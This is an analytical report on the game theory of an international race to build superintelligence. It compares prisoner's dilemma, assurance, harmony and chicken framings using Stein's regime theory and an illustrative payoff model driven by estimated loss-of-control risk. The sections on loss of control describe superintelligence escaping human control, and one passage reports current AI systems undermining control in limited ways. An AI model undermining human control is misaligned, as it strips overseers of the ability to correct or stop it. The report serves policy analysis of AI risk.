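# Is avoiding uncontrollable superintelligence a common-aversion problem or a prisoner's dilemma?

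## The question, and the four games behind it

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, and nobody is certain that it is possible, but many leading AI companies have made it their stated goal. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of such a system, and that the consequences would reach every country, not only the one that built it. But if a superintelligence that nobody controls would ruin every state, why would any state need a treaty to refrain from building one, when governments do not negotiate treaties promising not to poison their own reservoirs?

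The question became a practical one in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter called the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public supports building it. Most critics attacked the feasibility of the ban. Their objection, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report it in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, is that each state does better by carrying on whatever its rival does, so an American pause would only put China ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues dispute this with their own model. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

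Both sides of this dispute could accept that losing control of a superintelligence would be a disaster. They disagree about the structure of the choice that states face. If each state expects to control its own system and win supremacy with it, it gains by building one whether or not the other does, and a promise to stop is only as reliable as its enforcement. If each would rather nobody built one but fears that the other will, the obstacle is mistrust. The political scientist Arthur Stein drew a related distinction between dilemmas of common interests, where states must police one another, and dilemmas of common aversions, where they need only coordinate to avoid an outcome that none of them wants.

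### Superintelligence and loss of control

Researchers have no agreed definition of superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues take theirs from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and confine it to economically relevant domains. The Future of Life Institute defines it as AI that outperforms all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks". The difference between these definitions matters less for strategy than the distinction between superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system that only just met that definition would be roughly a match for its makers. A superintelligence would be far beyond them, which is the source of much of the doubt about control. For now, "Super Intelligence"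 in a US government document may mean only AI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires the government to use that phrase in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, with a proposed federal definition to follow within 60 days.

Bengio and colleagues, who drew on over 100 experts, describe loss of control as a scenario in which "one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that a system would need both the ability and the propensity to undermine human control, and that people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the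 ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control as well as those where AI systems actively undermine it.

Arguments about races between states rest on a narrower scenario, in which people can no longer correct, constrain or stop an AI system and the results are catastrophic for all states. The harm to all states is the most important condition. Roussel and colleagues call the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival. An accident that ruined only the country responsible would be a private risk, and its rival might not be worried by it.

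Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a disaster on this scale. They put typical median forecasts for extinction lower, at around 5 per cent, and warn that all such numbers carry considerable model uncertainty. There is little direct evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, published in August, records cases of current AI systems using limited abilities to undermine control, but treats them as evidence about component capabilities, not as a sign that today's systems could cause a full loss of control. Two governments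 could read this evidence in good faith and reach very different estimates.

### Two states and two choices

The simplest model of the problem has two states, A and B. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race (develop superintelligence as fast as possible) or restrain (hold back). Roussel and colleagues justify using only two players by arguing that very few states have the computing power and talent to compete. They also argue that a choice between two options is closer to how governments decide than a sliding scale of caution, though they concede that a third option, developing more slowly and more safely, would be a natural extension.

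The two choices give four possible outcomes for each state. Its payoff is R when both restrain, T when it races alone, P when both race, and S when it restrains while the rival races. The letters come from the older literature, where they abbreviate reward, temptation, punishment and the sucker's payoff. In the table, A's payoff is before the comma and B's is after it.

| | B restrains | B races |
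|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | R, R | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

Each letter is an expected value that includes the chance of catastrophe, so the values change when a state's beliefs about control change. The table also assumes that both states value the outcomes in the same way, though real rivals may not.

Game theorists look for two things in a table like this. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that serves a player better than the alternative whatever the other player does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate Nash equilibrium with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather sit together than alone. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The theory identifies these two outcomes as stable but does not predict which one the friends will reach.

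What a state should do depends only on how T compares with R if its rival holds back, and how P compares with S if its rival races. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, names these two differences, using a definition adapted from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. *Greed* is T minus R, the gain from racing against a rival that holds back. *Fear* is P minus S, the gain from racing against a rival that races. Each difference can be positive or negative, which gives four games.

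In all four games, both states prefer joint restraint to a joint race (R above P). If they don't, and racing is also dominant, game theorists call the situation deadlock, and the states have nothing to negotiate about.

### The four games

In the tables below, 3 stands for a state's best outcome and 0 for its worst.

When greed and fear are both positive, the game is a **prisoner's dilemma**: T is above R, R above P, and P above S.

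| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B restrains, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. The same holds for B, so racing is the dominant strategy for both. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each 1, although each would get 2 if both restrained. Reassurance doesn't help, because A would still race if it were certain that B would restrain. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the ordinary arms race as a leading example. Both sides build up because neither wants to disarm alone, although both would be better off disarmed.

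If greed is negative but fear is still positive, R is above T and P is above S. This is the **assurance game**, also called the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither choice is dominant, since each state wants to do what the other does. If B restrains, A prefers 3 to 2 and restrains as well; if B races, A prefers 1 to 0 and races. Joint restraint and the joint race are therefore both equilibria. Joint restraint is better for both states, but restraining is riskier, because it can yield 0 while racing always yields at least 1. If A puts the probability that B restrains at *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to it and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A should therefore restrain if *p* is above one half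 and race if it is below. Other payoffs would move this threshold. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each state restrains with probability one half, but it is unstable, because any small shift in expectations tips both states towards restraint or towards racing.

In **harmony** both differences are negative: R is above T, and S is above P.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
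| **A races** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here A does better by restraining whether B restrains (3 against 2) or races (1 against 0). Restraint is dominant and joint restraint is the only equilibrium, so no treaty is necessary. Roussel and colleagues call the corresponding region of their model "Safe Harmony". This game is the implicit assumption behind the puzzle about treaties. It requires each state to prefer that nobody races, and also to prefer restraint even when its rival races. A government might well have the first preference but not the second.

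The remaining combination, positive greed and negative fear, is **chicken**, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. The payoffs rank T > R > S > P.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each state prefers to race if the other restrains (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and to restrain if the other races (1 rather than 0). The equilibria are A racing alone and B racing alone, and each state prefers the one in which it races. Each therefore has a reason to commit to racing early and visibly, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. If both commit, both race and get 0, the worst payoff.

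Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each state randomises, and there the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. Using the ranks in the table as payoffs, each state races half the time, and both race together a quarter of the time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's version makes a joint race far worse, with payoffs of 0 for joint restraint, 1 for racing alone, −1 for giving way and −10 for a joint race. With those payoffs, each state races one time in ten, and both race together one time in a hundred. Making the disaster worse lowers the chance of a joint race but does not bring it to zero.

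### What turns on the answer

These differences affect what an agreement would have to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by cheating even if it trusts its partner, so the parties must be able to detect and punish cheating. In the table above, a state gains 1 by racing alone instead of keeping to joint restraint. If inspectors would catch it half the time, the penalty must be greater than 2 to deter it. Such a penalty removes the incentive to race alone, but each state may still prefer to race if the other does. In that case they are in an assurance game, and each must still trust the other to hold back.

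If the game is an assurance game from the start, joint restraint is worth keeping even without a penalty. Each side needs enough confidence that the other is holding back, and that the other has the same confidence in return. Inspection is still useful, but here its purpose is to let a state that is already keeping its word prove it.

A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game may settle for a treaty without penalties, which its rival will gain by breaking. A government that makes the opposite mistake may give up on a treaty that would have held and start a race, which gives its rival good reason to race too. Even identifying the right game doesn't settle whether states can make an agreement work. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, but they allow that one could fail for practical reasons, including the lack of any means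 to verify it.

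## What makes a danger a common aversion

Arthur Stein set out his two dilemmas in the article *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) to explain why states that answer to no higher authority bind themselves with international arrangements. He reprinted it with slight changes as a chapter of *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990). His examples come from trade, arms control and air traffic, so his categories may not fit a race to build superintelligence.

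Political scientists call such an arrangement a regime. Stein uses the word narrowly, only for cases where states' behaviour results from joint decisions. An arms race doesn't qualify because each side still decides alone, even though it responds to the other. (Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of international regimes*, criticise a broader usage that counts any regular pattern of behaviour, which would include an arms race.) Stein finds two situations in which a self-interested state would give up deciding alone.

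### Common interests and common aversions

A dilemma of common interests arises when states deciding separately reach an equilibrium that all of them like less than some other outcome. Economists call such an equilibrium Pareto-deficient. The prisoner's dilemma is the classic case. One of Stein's examples is trade policy in the 1930s. All countries would have been richer under free trade, but any one of them could gain by restricting imports while the others stayed open. When they all restricted imports, trade collapsed and everyone's income fell.

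To escape a prisoner's dilemma, each state has to keep acting against its immediate interest. Stein calls this *collaboration*. The agreement must specify what counts as cheating, and each party must be able to spot cheating at once. His examples are the SALT agreements on nuclear arms between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the International Coffee Agreement, whose members divided up a market and set up an extensive system to enforce the shares.

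In a dilemma of common aversions, each party's best choice depends on what the other does, no single outcome is best for both, and there is at least one outcome that both want to avoid. There are several equilibria, and parties who choose separately may fail to reach any of them. The simplest example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. On Stein's scale, 1 is the most preferred outcome and 0 the least.

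| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither driver cares which side they use, provided they both use the same one, so a convention solves the problem. Coordination is harder when the parties prefer different equilibria. Stein imagines two cars arriving at a crossroads at the same moment. Both drivers want above all to avoid a collision, and neither wants both cars to wait, but each would like to go first. The table below ranks the outcomes from 3 to 0.

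| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| **A goes** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

In both equilibria one driver goes and the other waits. The rule for who goes first can depend on who the drivers are, with Cadillacs going before Volkswagens, for example, which Stein calls "coordination for the powerful". It can also depend on circumstance. If the driver on the right always goes first, everyone sometimes gets the better outcome.

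Stein calls the remedy for common aversions *coordination*, and argues that it is self-enforcing. A driver who keeps left where everyone else keeps right crashes straight away. For Stein, the harm from breaking the rule must be immediate and must come from the breach itself, not from other people's later response. By that standard, a treaty that states keep only because they fear retaliation is not self-enforcing. Nor does anyone have a reason to break a coordination rule secretly. A state that dislikes the rule can gain only by breaking it in public, at some loss to itself, to push the others towards a different equilibrium. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, control centres must have English speakers on duty for pilots who don't speak the local language. Pilots have no reason to use a language the controller can't understand, so nobody needs to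 send inspectors to check that they comply.

### Where Stein puts assurance and chicken

Stein leaves the assurance game outside both dilemmas, although it seems to fit a shared fear, since both parties want joint restraint and each worries only about what the other will do. He argues that because the parties agree on the best outcome, they will reach it by acting separately as long as each knows what the other prefers. He acknowledges a second, worse equilibrium, which they reach if each picks the option with the least bad worst case, but he expects them to avoid it if they know each other's preferences. In a note he allows that a regime might arise even here, solely to supply that knowledge. His example is extradition. Some states hand over fugitives on an informal promise of reciprocity, while others insist on a treaty, which gives them only assurance about the other side's behaviour.

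His confidence is harder to justify for superintelligence. A government can read another country's extradition statute, but it has no comparable way to learn a rival's preferences about a technology nobody has built. Even knowing those preferences might not be enough to secure restraint. Suppose A and B both prefer joint restraint and each knows that the other does. If A still expects B to race, perhaps because it thinks B distrusts it, A's best choice is to race.

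Stein counts chicken as a dilemma of common aversions, with a complication. The payoffs are those of the crossroads, except that when both parties hold back, each gets its second-best outcome instead of its third. When two cars wait at a crossroads, both drivers are wasting time and would be better off if either one moved. In chicken, each driver would rather both swerve than be the only one to swerve and lose face.

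Chicken therefore has two possible remedies. The parties can coordinate on one of the equilibria, in which only one of them gives way, or they can collaborate so that both do. If they collaborate, each will be tempted to go straight, and Stein says that this arrangement does not enforce itself. His example of collaboration is no-fault insurance.

Specialists disagree about whether chicken is a coordination problem. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Stein cites, requires a coordination problem to have at least two equilibria in which neither party could make anyone better off by changing its own choice. Chicken fails that test because the driver who goes straight could help the other by swerving too. Fearon (1998) notes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the political scientist Stephen Krasner groups chicken with the prisoner's dilemma, whereas most game theorists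 see it as coordination between parties with conflicting interests.

### Why a shared fear is not enough

In ordinary speech, a common aversion is any outcome that everyone dreads. Stein's term also requires that each party's best choice depend on what the other does, and that the parties disagree about which outcome is best. Evidence that governments all fear losing control of a superintelligence shows a common aversion in the ordinary sense, but only a common aversion in Stein's sense would support the conclusion that an agreement between them will enforce itself.

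The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the two senses differ. Both players prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but they race anyway. Stein says that parties to a dilemma of common interests are averse to the equilibrium they reach. Their aversion doesn't prevent this outcome, because neither can bring about joint restraint alone.

Stein makes the same point about the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture ruin it by overgrazing. Each herder would most like to be the only one using the pasture. The second choice is for everyone to hold back, the third is a free-for-all, even one that ruins the pasture, and the last is to hold back while the others graze. Because ruin is not the outcome each herder most wants to avoid, Stein classes the commons as a dilemma of common interests rather than a common aversion, even though nobody wants the pasture destroyed. A government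 that would rather take part in a dangerous AI race than watch its rival win one has the same ranking, even if it sincerely fears the danger.

Countries can change how they rank the outcomes while the danger stays the same. Stein describes how countries once shared out radio frequencies by claiming whichever were free and registering them with an international board. They all wanted to avoid interference, and coordination was enough to avoid it. Then the number of states grew and the band filled up. Some third-world countries now considered having no place on the air the worst outcome, and preferred a jammed signal in the hope that the other broadcaster would eventually give up. In the notation used for the AI race, S had fallen below P. These countries called for planned allocation to replace first come, first served. In Stein's terms, they were demanding collaboration.

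In a race to build a system that nobody could control, a single racer is enough to create the danger, unlike in the two driving examples. Drivers choosing a side of the road are in danger only if they choose different sides, so agreeing on either side removes it. Two drivers heading for each other crash only if both go straight, so it is enough for one to swerve. But if a state racing alone would probably lose control of its system, its rival's decision to give way would not remove the danger, and there is little point in coordinating on who goes first.

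Suppose that a race by either state were certain to ruin both. Joint restraint would then be the only outcome that either wanted, and the other three would be equally bad. Because the two states would share this fear completely, they would have the same favourite outcome, which puts their situation outside Stein's definition of a common aversion. It lies on the border between assurance and harmony, and Stein thinks that neither game calls for a regime.

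If the danger is less than certain and the states are in an assurance game, the common-aversion model fits poorly for another reason. A driver who sees a collision coming can do better by changing course, but a state in a joint race does worse by stopping alone. The race that both states fear is therefore as self-enforcing as the mutual restraint they want, and it isn't the worst outcome for either of them.

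Chicken does meet Stein's conditions, and a race might have that structure if two racers were much more dangerous than one. But the self-enforcing arrangement in chicken is for one state to race while the other stands aside. A moratorium that binds both is the collaborative remedy, and it needs monitoring because it would not enforce itself, even where the joint race is a common aversion in Stein's full sense.

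The two states may also have different preferences. Suppose that A would race regardless of what B did, while B would race only if A did. Both will race, although both would prefer that neither did. Stein treats cases like this as dilemmas of common interests and expects the resulting regime to be lopsided. In this example, most of the rules would have to stop A from racing, and B would mainly need proof that A had stopped.

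All of this assumes that states care about how well they do, not how far ahead they are. Stein argues that a state that cares only about the gap between itself and its rival has no interests or aversions in common with it. The four games of the previous section support his argument. In each of them T is higher than S, so racing puts a state ahead of a rival that holds back and keeps it level with a rival that races. For a state that cares only about the gap, racing is therefore the dominant strategy in every game, including harmony. Joint restraint and a joint race both leave a gap of zero, so such a state would be indifferent between them even if the joint race destroyed both countries. Few governments can be that indifferent to their own destruction, but a milder concern with relative position also makes racing more attractive, because it raises the value of racing alone and lowers the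 value of being left behind.

### Other classifications

Stein's work was one of several attempts to stop treating every failure of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), Snidal calls this practice mistaken and compares the two games while varying the number of strategies, repetitions and players and the distribution of power among the players. He concludes that the two games have different effects on how formal, stable and adaptable a regime will be, and that the coordination model should supplement the prisoner's dilemma, not replace it. Stein regards many of Snidal's points as restatements and extensions of his own.

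Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, argues that multilateral institutions may be a feasible and efficient solution to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems. She also discusses *suasion games*, in which the parties' interests are lopsided. Aggarwal and Dupont, in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, build a suasion game from one player with harmony preferences and another with chicken preferences. The first cooperates whatever the second does, and the second takes advantage of this. In an AI version of this game, one state would hold back regardless, and its rival, knowing this, would race alone. Both could rank a joint race as the worst outcome, but that shared aversion would not restrain the rival.

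Aggarwal and Dupont, unlike Stein, treat assurance games as a separate category. They agree with him that cooperation is unlikely to fail, because both players prefer the same outcome, but they stress that doubt about a partner can push a player to the safer choice. They also note that assurance games can arise when a shared good exists only if everyone contributes, so nobody gains by leaving the work to others. Financial stability is partly such a good, since every major financial centre must help to maintain it.

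A ban on superintelligence looks like a good of this kind. If one uncontrolled system is enough to ruin everyone, the ban protects nobody unless every state able to build such a system observes it. This is probably the best structural reason to expect an assurance game, but it doesn't hold if a state expects to gain more from breaking the ban than it would lose in protection.

Fearon objects to sorting problems into coordination and collaboration. He argues that a treaty nearly always has many possible versions and that states disagree about which is best, so they must first bargain over the terms. They then usually face incentives to renege, so they must also enforce the agreement. He models bargaining as a contest in which each side can hold out for better terms, and enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement gets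 easier, because cheating today would lose them future cooperation. But the terms also matter for longer, so each side has more reason to hold out, and agreement may come late.

Two governments that both wanted to halt the development of superintelligence would face this problem immediately. They would have to agree on which systems the halt covered and whether the leading country could keep its lead. If the halt were meant to last for decades, those terms would be worth fighting over. If each government would rather sign on the other's terms than keep racing, negotiating the treaty is a dilemma of common aversions, though complying with it may be a different game.

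Fearon also objects that the theory can show what follows from a given ranking of the outcomes but gives no guidance on how to determine that ranking, so most of the real argument is about preferences. This objection applies to every classification here.

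## How the expected risk of losing control changes the game

Deriving the ranking of outcomes from something more basic partly answers Fearon's objection. R, T, P and S follow arithmetically from how much a state values winning, losing and ruin, and how likely it thinks a superintelligence is to escape control. The small model below is original to this report. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and are not estimates of what any government believes.

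### From a belief to four payoffs

In this example, a safe win, in which a state builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, is worth 1 to that state and 0 to its rival. Joint restraint is worth 0.6 to each state, and a catastrophe is worth −2 to each, whoever causes it.

These figures describe the gambles a state would accept. A state that values joint restraint at 0.6 finds it as good as a lottery in which it has a 60 per cent chance of winning safely and its rival has a 40 per cent chance. A state that values catastrophe at −2 would risk it to escape certain defeat, so long as the chance of catastrophe was no more than one in three and it would otherwise win safely. (A two-thirds chance of 1 and a one-third chance of −2 average 0, the value of defeat.) Many people would call such a government reckless, so there is good reason to vary the figure later.

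Both states attach the same control risk, *p*, to any superintelligence, regardless of who builds it. States that trust their own system more than their rival's need a different model. A state that races alone is sure to finish. In a joint race each state is equally likely to finish first, and the race ends there. The payoffs are then:

- R = 0.6, because nobody builds the system.
- T = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−2) = 1 − 3*p*. The lone racer wins if control holds and suffers the catastrophe if it fails.
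- P = (1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × (−2) = 0.5 − 2.5*p*. If control holds, each racer has an even chance of being the winner.
- S = (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−2) = −2*p*. The state that holds back can't win, but it suffers the catastrophe all the same.

Suppose both states think control will probably hold, and put *p* at 5 per cent. Then T is 0.85, R is 0.6, P is 0.375 and S is −0.1. Because T > R > P > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states race and each gets an expected payoff of 0.375, although each would get 0.6 if both held back.

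If *p* is instead 30 per cent, T falls to 0.1, P to −0.25 and S to −0.6, while R stays at 0.6. R is now above T and P is still above S, so the states are in an assurance game. They value winning, losing and catastrophe as they did before, and only their estimate of the risk has changed.

The switch happens where T equals R. Setting 1 − 3*p* equal to 0.6 gives

*p* = (1 − 0.6) / (1 + 2) = 0.4 / 3, or about 13 per cent.

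The numerator is what a state gains by moving from joint restraint to a safe win. The denominator is how much worse a catastrophe is for the state than a safe win. The gain is worth the risk only if the state expects the chance of losing control to be below 13 per cent.

The threshold also depends on how much the two states value joint restraint. If they expected to share large benefits from weaker, safer AI in the meantime, they might value restraint at 0.8, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. If they saw a pause as a stalemate worth only 0.4, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent, and they would be in deadlock at any *p* below 4 per cent.

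### How bad a catastrophe has to be

A value of −2 makes catastrophe a fairly modest disaster, because the drop from defeat to catastrophe is only twice the drop from victory to defeat. If catastrophe is worth −20, the threshold becomes 0.4 / 21, or about 2 per cent. The middle column below expresses each value as a choice that is easier to judge.

| Value of catastrophe | Highest risk of catastrophe worth running to turn certain defeat into victory | Control risk above which racing alone stops paying |
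|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 40% |
| −2 | 33% | 13% |
| −5 | 17% | 7% |
| −20 | 5% | 2% |
| −100 | 1% | 0.4% |

The first row belongs to a government that thinks living under its rival's supremacy would be as bad as extinction. It would race alone at any risk up to 40 per cent. Such a government may fear extinction as much as any other does, but it fears defeat equally, and the model compares the two. For a similar reason, Roussel and colleagues allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of a safe win, so that in their model an uncontrolled superintelligence can be worse than subordination to a rival.

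The state prefers joint restraint to racing alone when the risk of losing control, multiplied by the drop in value from victory to catastrophe, exceeds 0.4. A government that halves its estimate of the risk but doubles the drop gets the same product. A probability of doom therefore isn't enough to identify the game, and people who quote one often mean different things by it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean literal extinction while others use a looser definition, and that no scientific method exists for setting the odds of either.

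Two well-known estimates show the difficulty. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a range of 10 to 25 per cent, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes in its case for a worldwide halt. But Amodei was describing something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which might not kill everyone. If everyone's death counts as −20, a state that shared Hinton's view would be well inside the assurance game. If the event Amodei describes counts as −2, the threshold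 falls within his range.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, and gives the example of a state that puts the risk of losing control at 10 per cent. In the model here, such a state is in an assurance game only if it values catastrophe below −3. If it valued catastrophe at −2, it would still gain by racing alone.

AI researchers' risk estimates also fall on both sides of the line between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) compared language models' answers with those of 1,321 researchers in a 2023 survey. The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The researchers' median answer was 5 per cent, their mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90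 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. If the payoff from catastrophe is −2, two states that accept the median estimate would be in a prisoner's dilemma, while two that accept the mean would be in an assurance game. If the payoff is −20, both pairs would be in an assurance game.

The next round of the survey, with answers from December 2024, came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the researchers put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. At −2, then, racing alone would be attractive on the estimates of roughly half the researchers and unattractive on those of at least a quarter. At −20, the estimates of at least half favour restraint. Only about one in ten of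 those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

These answers are also not quite estimates of *p*, which in the model is the risk of losing control of a superintelligence once somebody has built it. The survey question covers harm from AI by any route, including deliberate misuse, and allows for the possibility that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. A researcher who answers 5 per cent, but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone will build a superintelligence, might put *p* at 10 per cent.

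Some people think the risk is so low that no plausible severity would make a difference. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun's published estimate as below 0.01 per cent. A state that accepted his figure would have to value catastrophe at about −4,000 before the danger deterred it from racing alone.

### Why racing remains the best reply to a racer

So far, raising the control risk or the severity of catastrophe has changed only what a state does when it expects its rival to hold back. When both states race at a control risk of 30 per cent, each expects a payoff of −0.25. Each would prefer its rival to win safely, which is worth 0, but it can't choose that outcome.

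Once B races, B's system may escape control, and A is exposed to that danger whether or not it takes part. If A restrains, it bears the whole danger and has no chance of winning. If A races, it faces the same danger, since every system carries the same risk, and it wins half the time when control holds. The gain from joining in is

P − S = (0.5 − 2.5*p*) − (−2*p*) = (1 − *p*) / 2.

The value of catastrophe cancels out of the gain from joining a race, so changing it from −2 to −20 or −2,000 makes racing alone less attractive but doesn't change that gain. The gain shrinks as the risk of catastrophe grows, and reaches zero only when catastrophe is certain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk as more than 95 per cent. At 95 per cent the gain is still 0.025. Two states that shared his estimate would both race if each expected the other to, even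 though catastrophe would be almost certain.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model with a rather different structure but the same feature. Both countries suffer a shared harm if either one accelerates its development of AGI. A country that expects its rival to accelerate always does better by accelerating too, however large the harm, because it will suffer that harm anyway.

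This is hard to believe as a prediction about governments that expect to die, so the assumptions behind it deserve some attention. One is that racing uses no resources. If the money and computers it takes would be worth even 0.05 to a state in other uses, joining the race stops being worthwhile when *p* passes 90 per cent. That would keep two governments that agreed with Yudkowsky about the risk out of the race, but not two that put it at 50 per cent.

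Another assumption is that a state which holds back has no chance of finishing first. In the model used by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still finish before its rival, and with a safe system, so holding back can lower the danger as well as help its rival. This is why they find a region of harmony even though a second racer adds no danger of its own. Dropping the assumption here has a similar effect. At a control risk of 30 per cent, restraint becomes the better reply to a racer if a careful, slower programme has more than about a 22 per cent chance of finishing first with a system that stays under control. A state that halts its programme completely has no chance of doing so.

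The remaining and most doubtful assumption is that two states racing each other are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one state racing alone.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

A second racer could increase the risk of losing control in at least two ways. It might finish its own system after losing the race, and that system could also escape control. Roussel and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that the race stops when one state succeeds, and they list it among the complications for later work. Pressure from a close rival might also lead both states to cut corners, making the first system less safe than one built without competition.

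Abraham and colleagues also keep the danger fixed, by assuming that one accelerating country is enough to produce the whole catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries made a catastrophe more likely than one. The illustrative model can show how.

*p* is still the risk when one state races alone, and *p*₂ is the risk when both race. The payoffs R, T and S don't change, but P becomes 0.5 − 2.5*p*₂. When *p*₂ is high enough, P drops below S, and a state's best reply to a racing rival is to hold back.

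Whether A should join depends only on the cases in which B, racing alone, would have kept control and won, since nothing A does will help in the others. If A stays out, it gets 0. If A joins, the competition causes a catastrophe with probability *x*, and A gets −2. Otherwise A has an even chance of winning. Joining is therefore worth 0.5 × (1 − *x*) − 2*x*, which is negative once *x* exceeds 20 per cent.

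So when catastrophe is worth −2, the game depends on whether a lone racer is more than 13 per cent likely to lose control, and whether a second racer is more than 20 per cent likely to cause control to be lost when a lone racer would have kept it. If neither is true, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if both are true, they are in harmony. If only the first is true, they are in an assurance game, and if only the second is true, they are in chicken.

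| Risk if one races (*p*) | Risk if both race (*p*₂) | R | T | P | S | Order | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.375 | −0.1 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.6 | R > T > P > S | Assurance |
| 30% | 51% | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.775 | −0.6 | R > T > S > P | Harmony |
| 10% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 | T > R > S > P | Chicken |

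The 51 per cent in the harmony row assumes that both states complete a system and that each system has an independent 30 per cent chance of escaping control. Both systems stay under control with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so at least one escapes with probability 0.51. A does better by staying out of the race, even though B is racing and may well ruin them both, because A's system could escape in cases where B's would have stayed under control. If the risks were independent like this, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma up to a control risk of 13 per cent, an assurance game between 13 and 20 per cent, and harmony above that.

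However, it is a strong assumption that the chances are separate. Two states that trained their systems by similar methods might make the same mistake, so that either both systems would escape control or neither would. In that case the second system adds no risk, *p*₂ equals *p*, and the game is again an assurance game.

If each system alone carries a 10 per cent risk, the game becomes Chicken only if competition makes the systems themselves more dangerous. Two separate risks of 10 per cent give a joint risk of only 19 per cent, and at that level each state would still want to join a race. For the risk to reach the 40 per cent in the table, each system's own risk must rise to about 23 per cent if both states finish. If only the first system counts, its risk must rise to 40 per cent.

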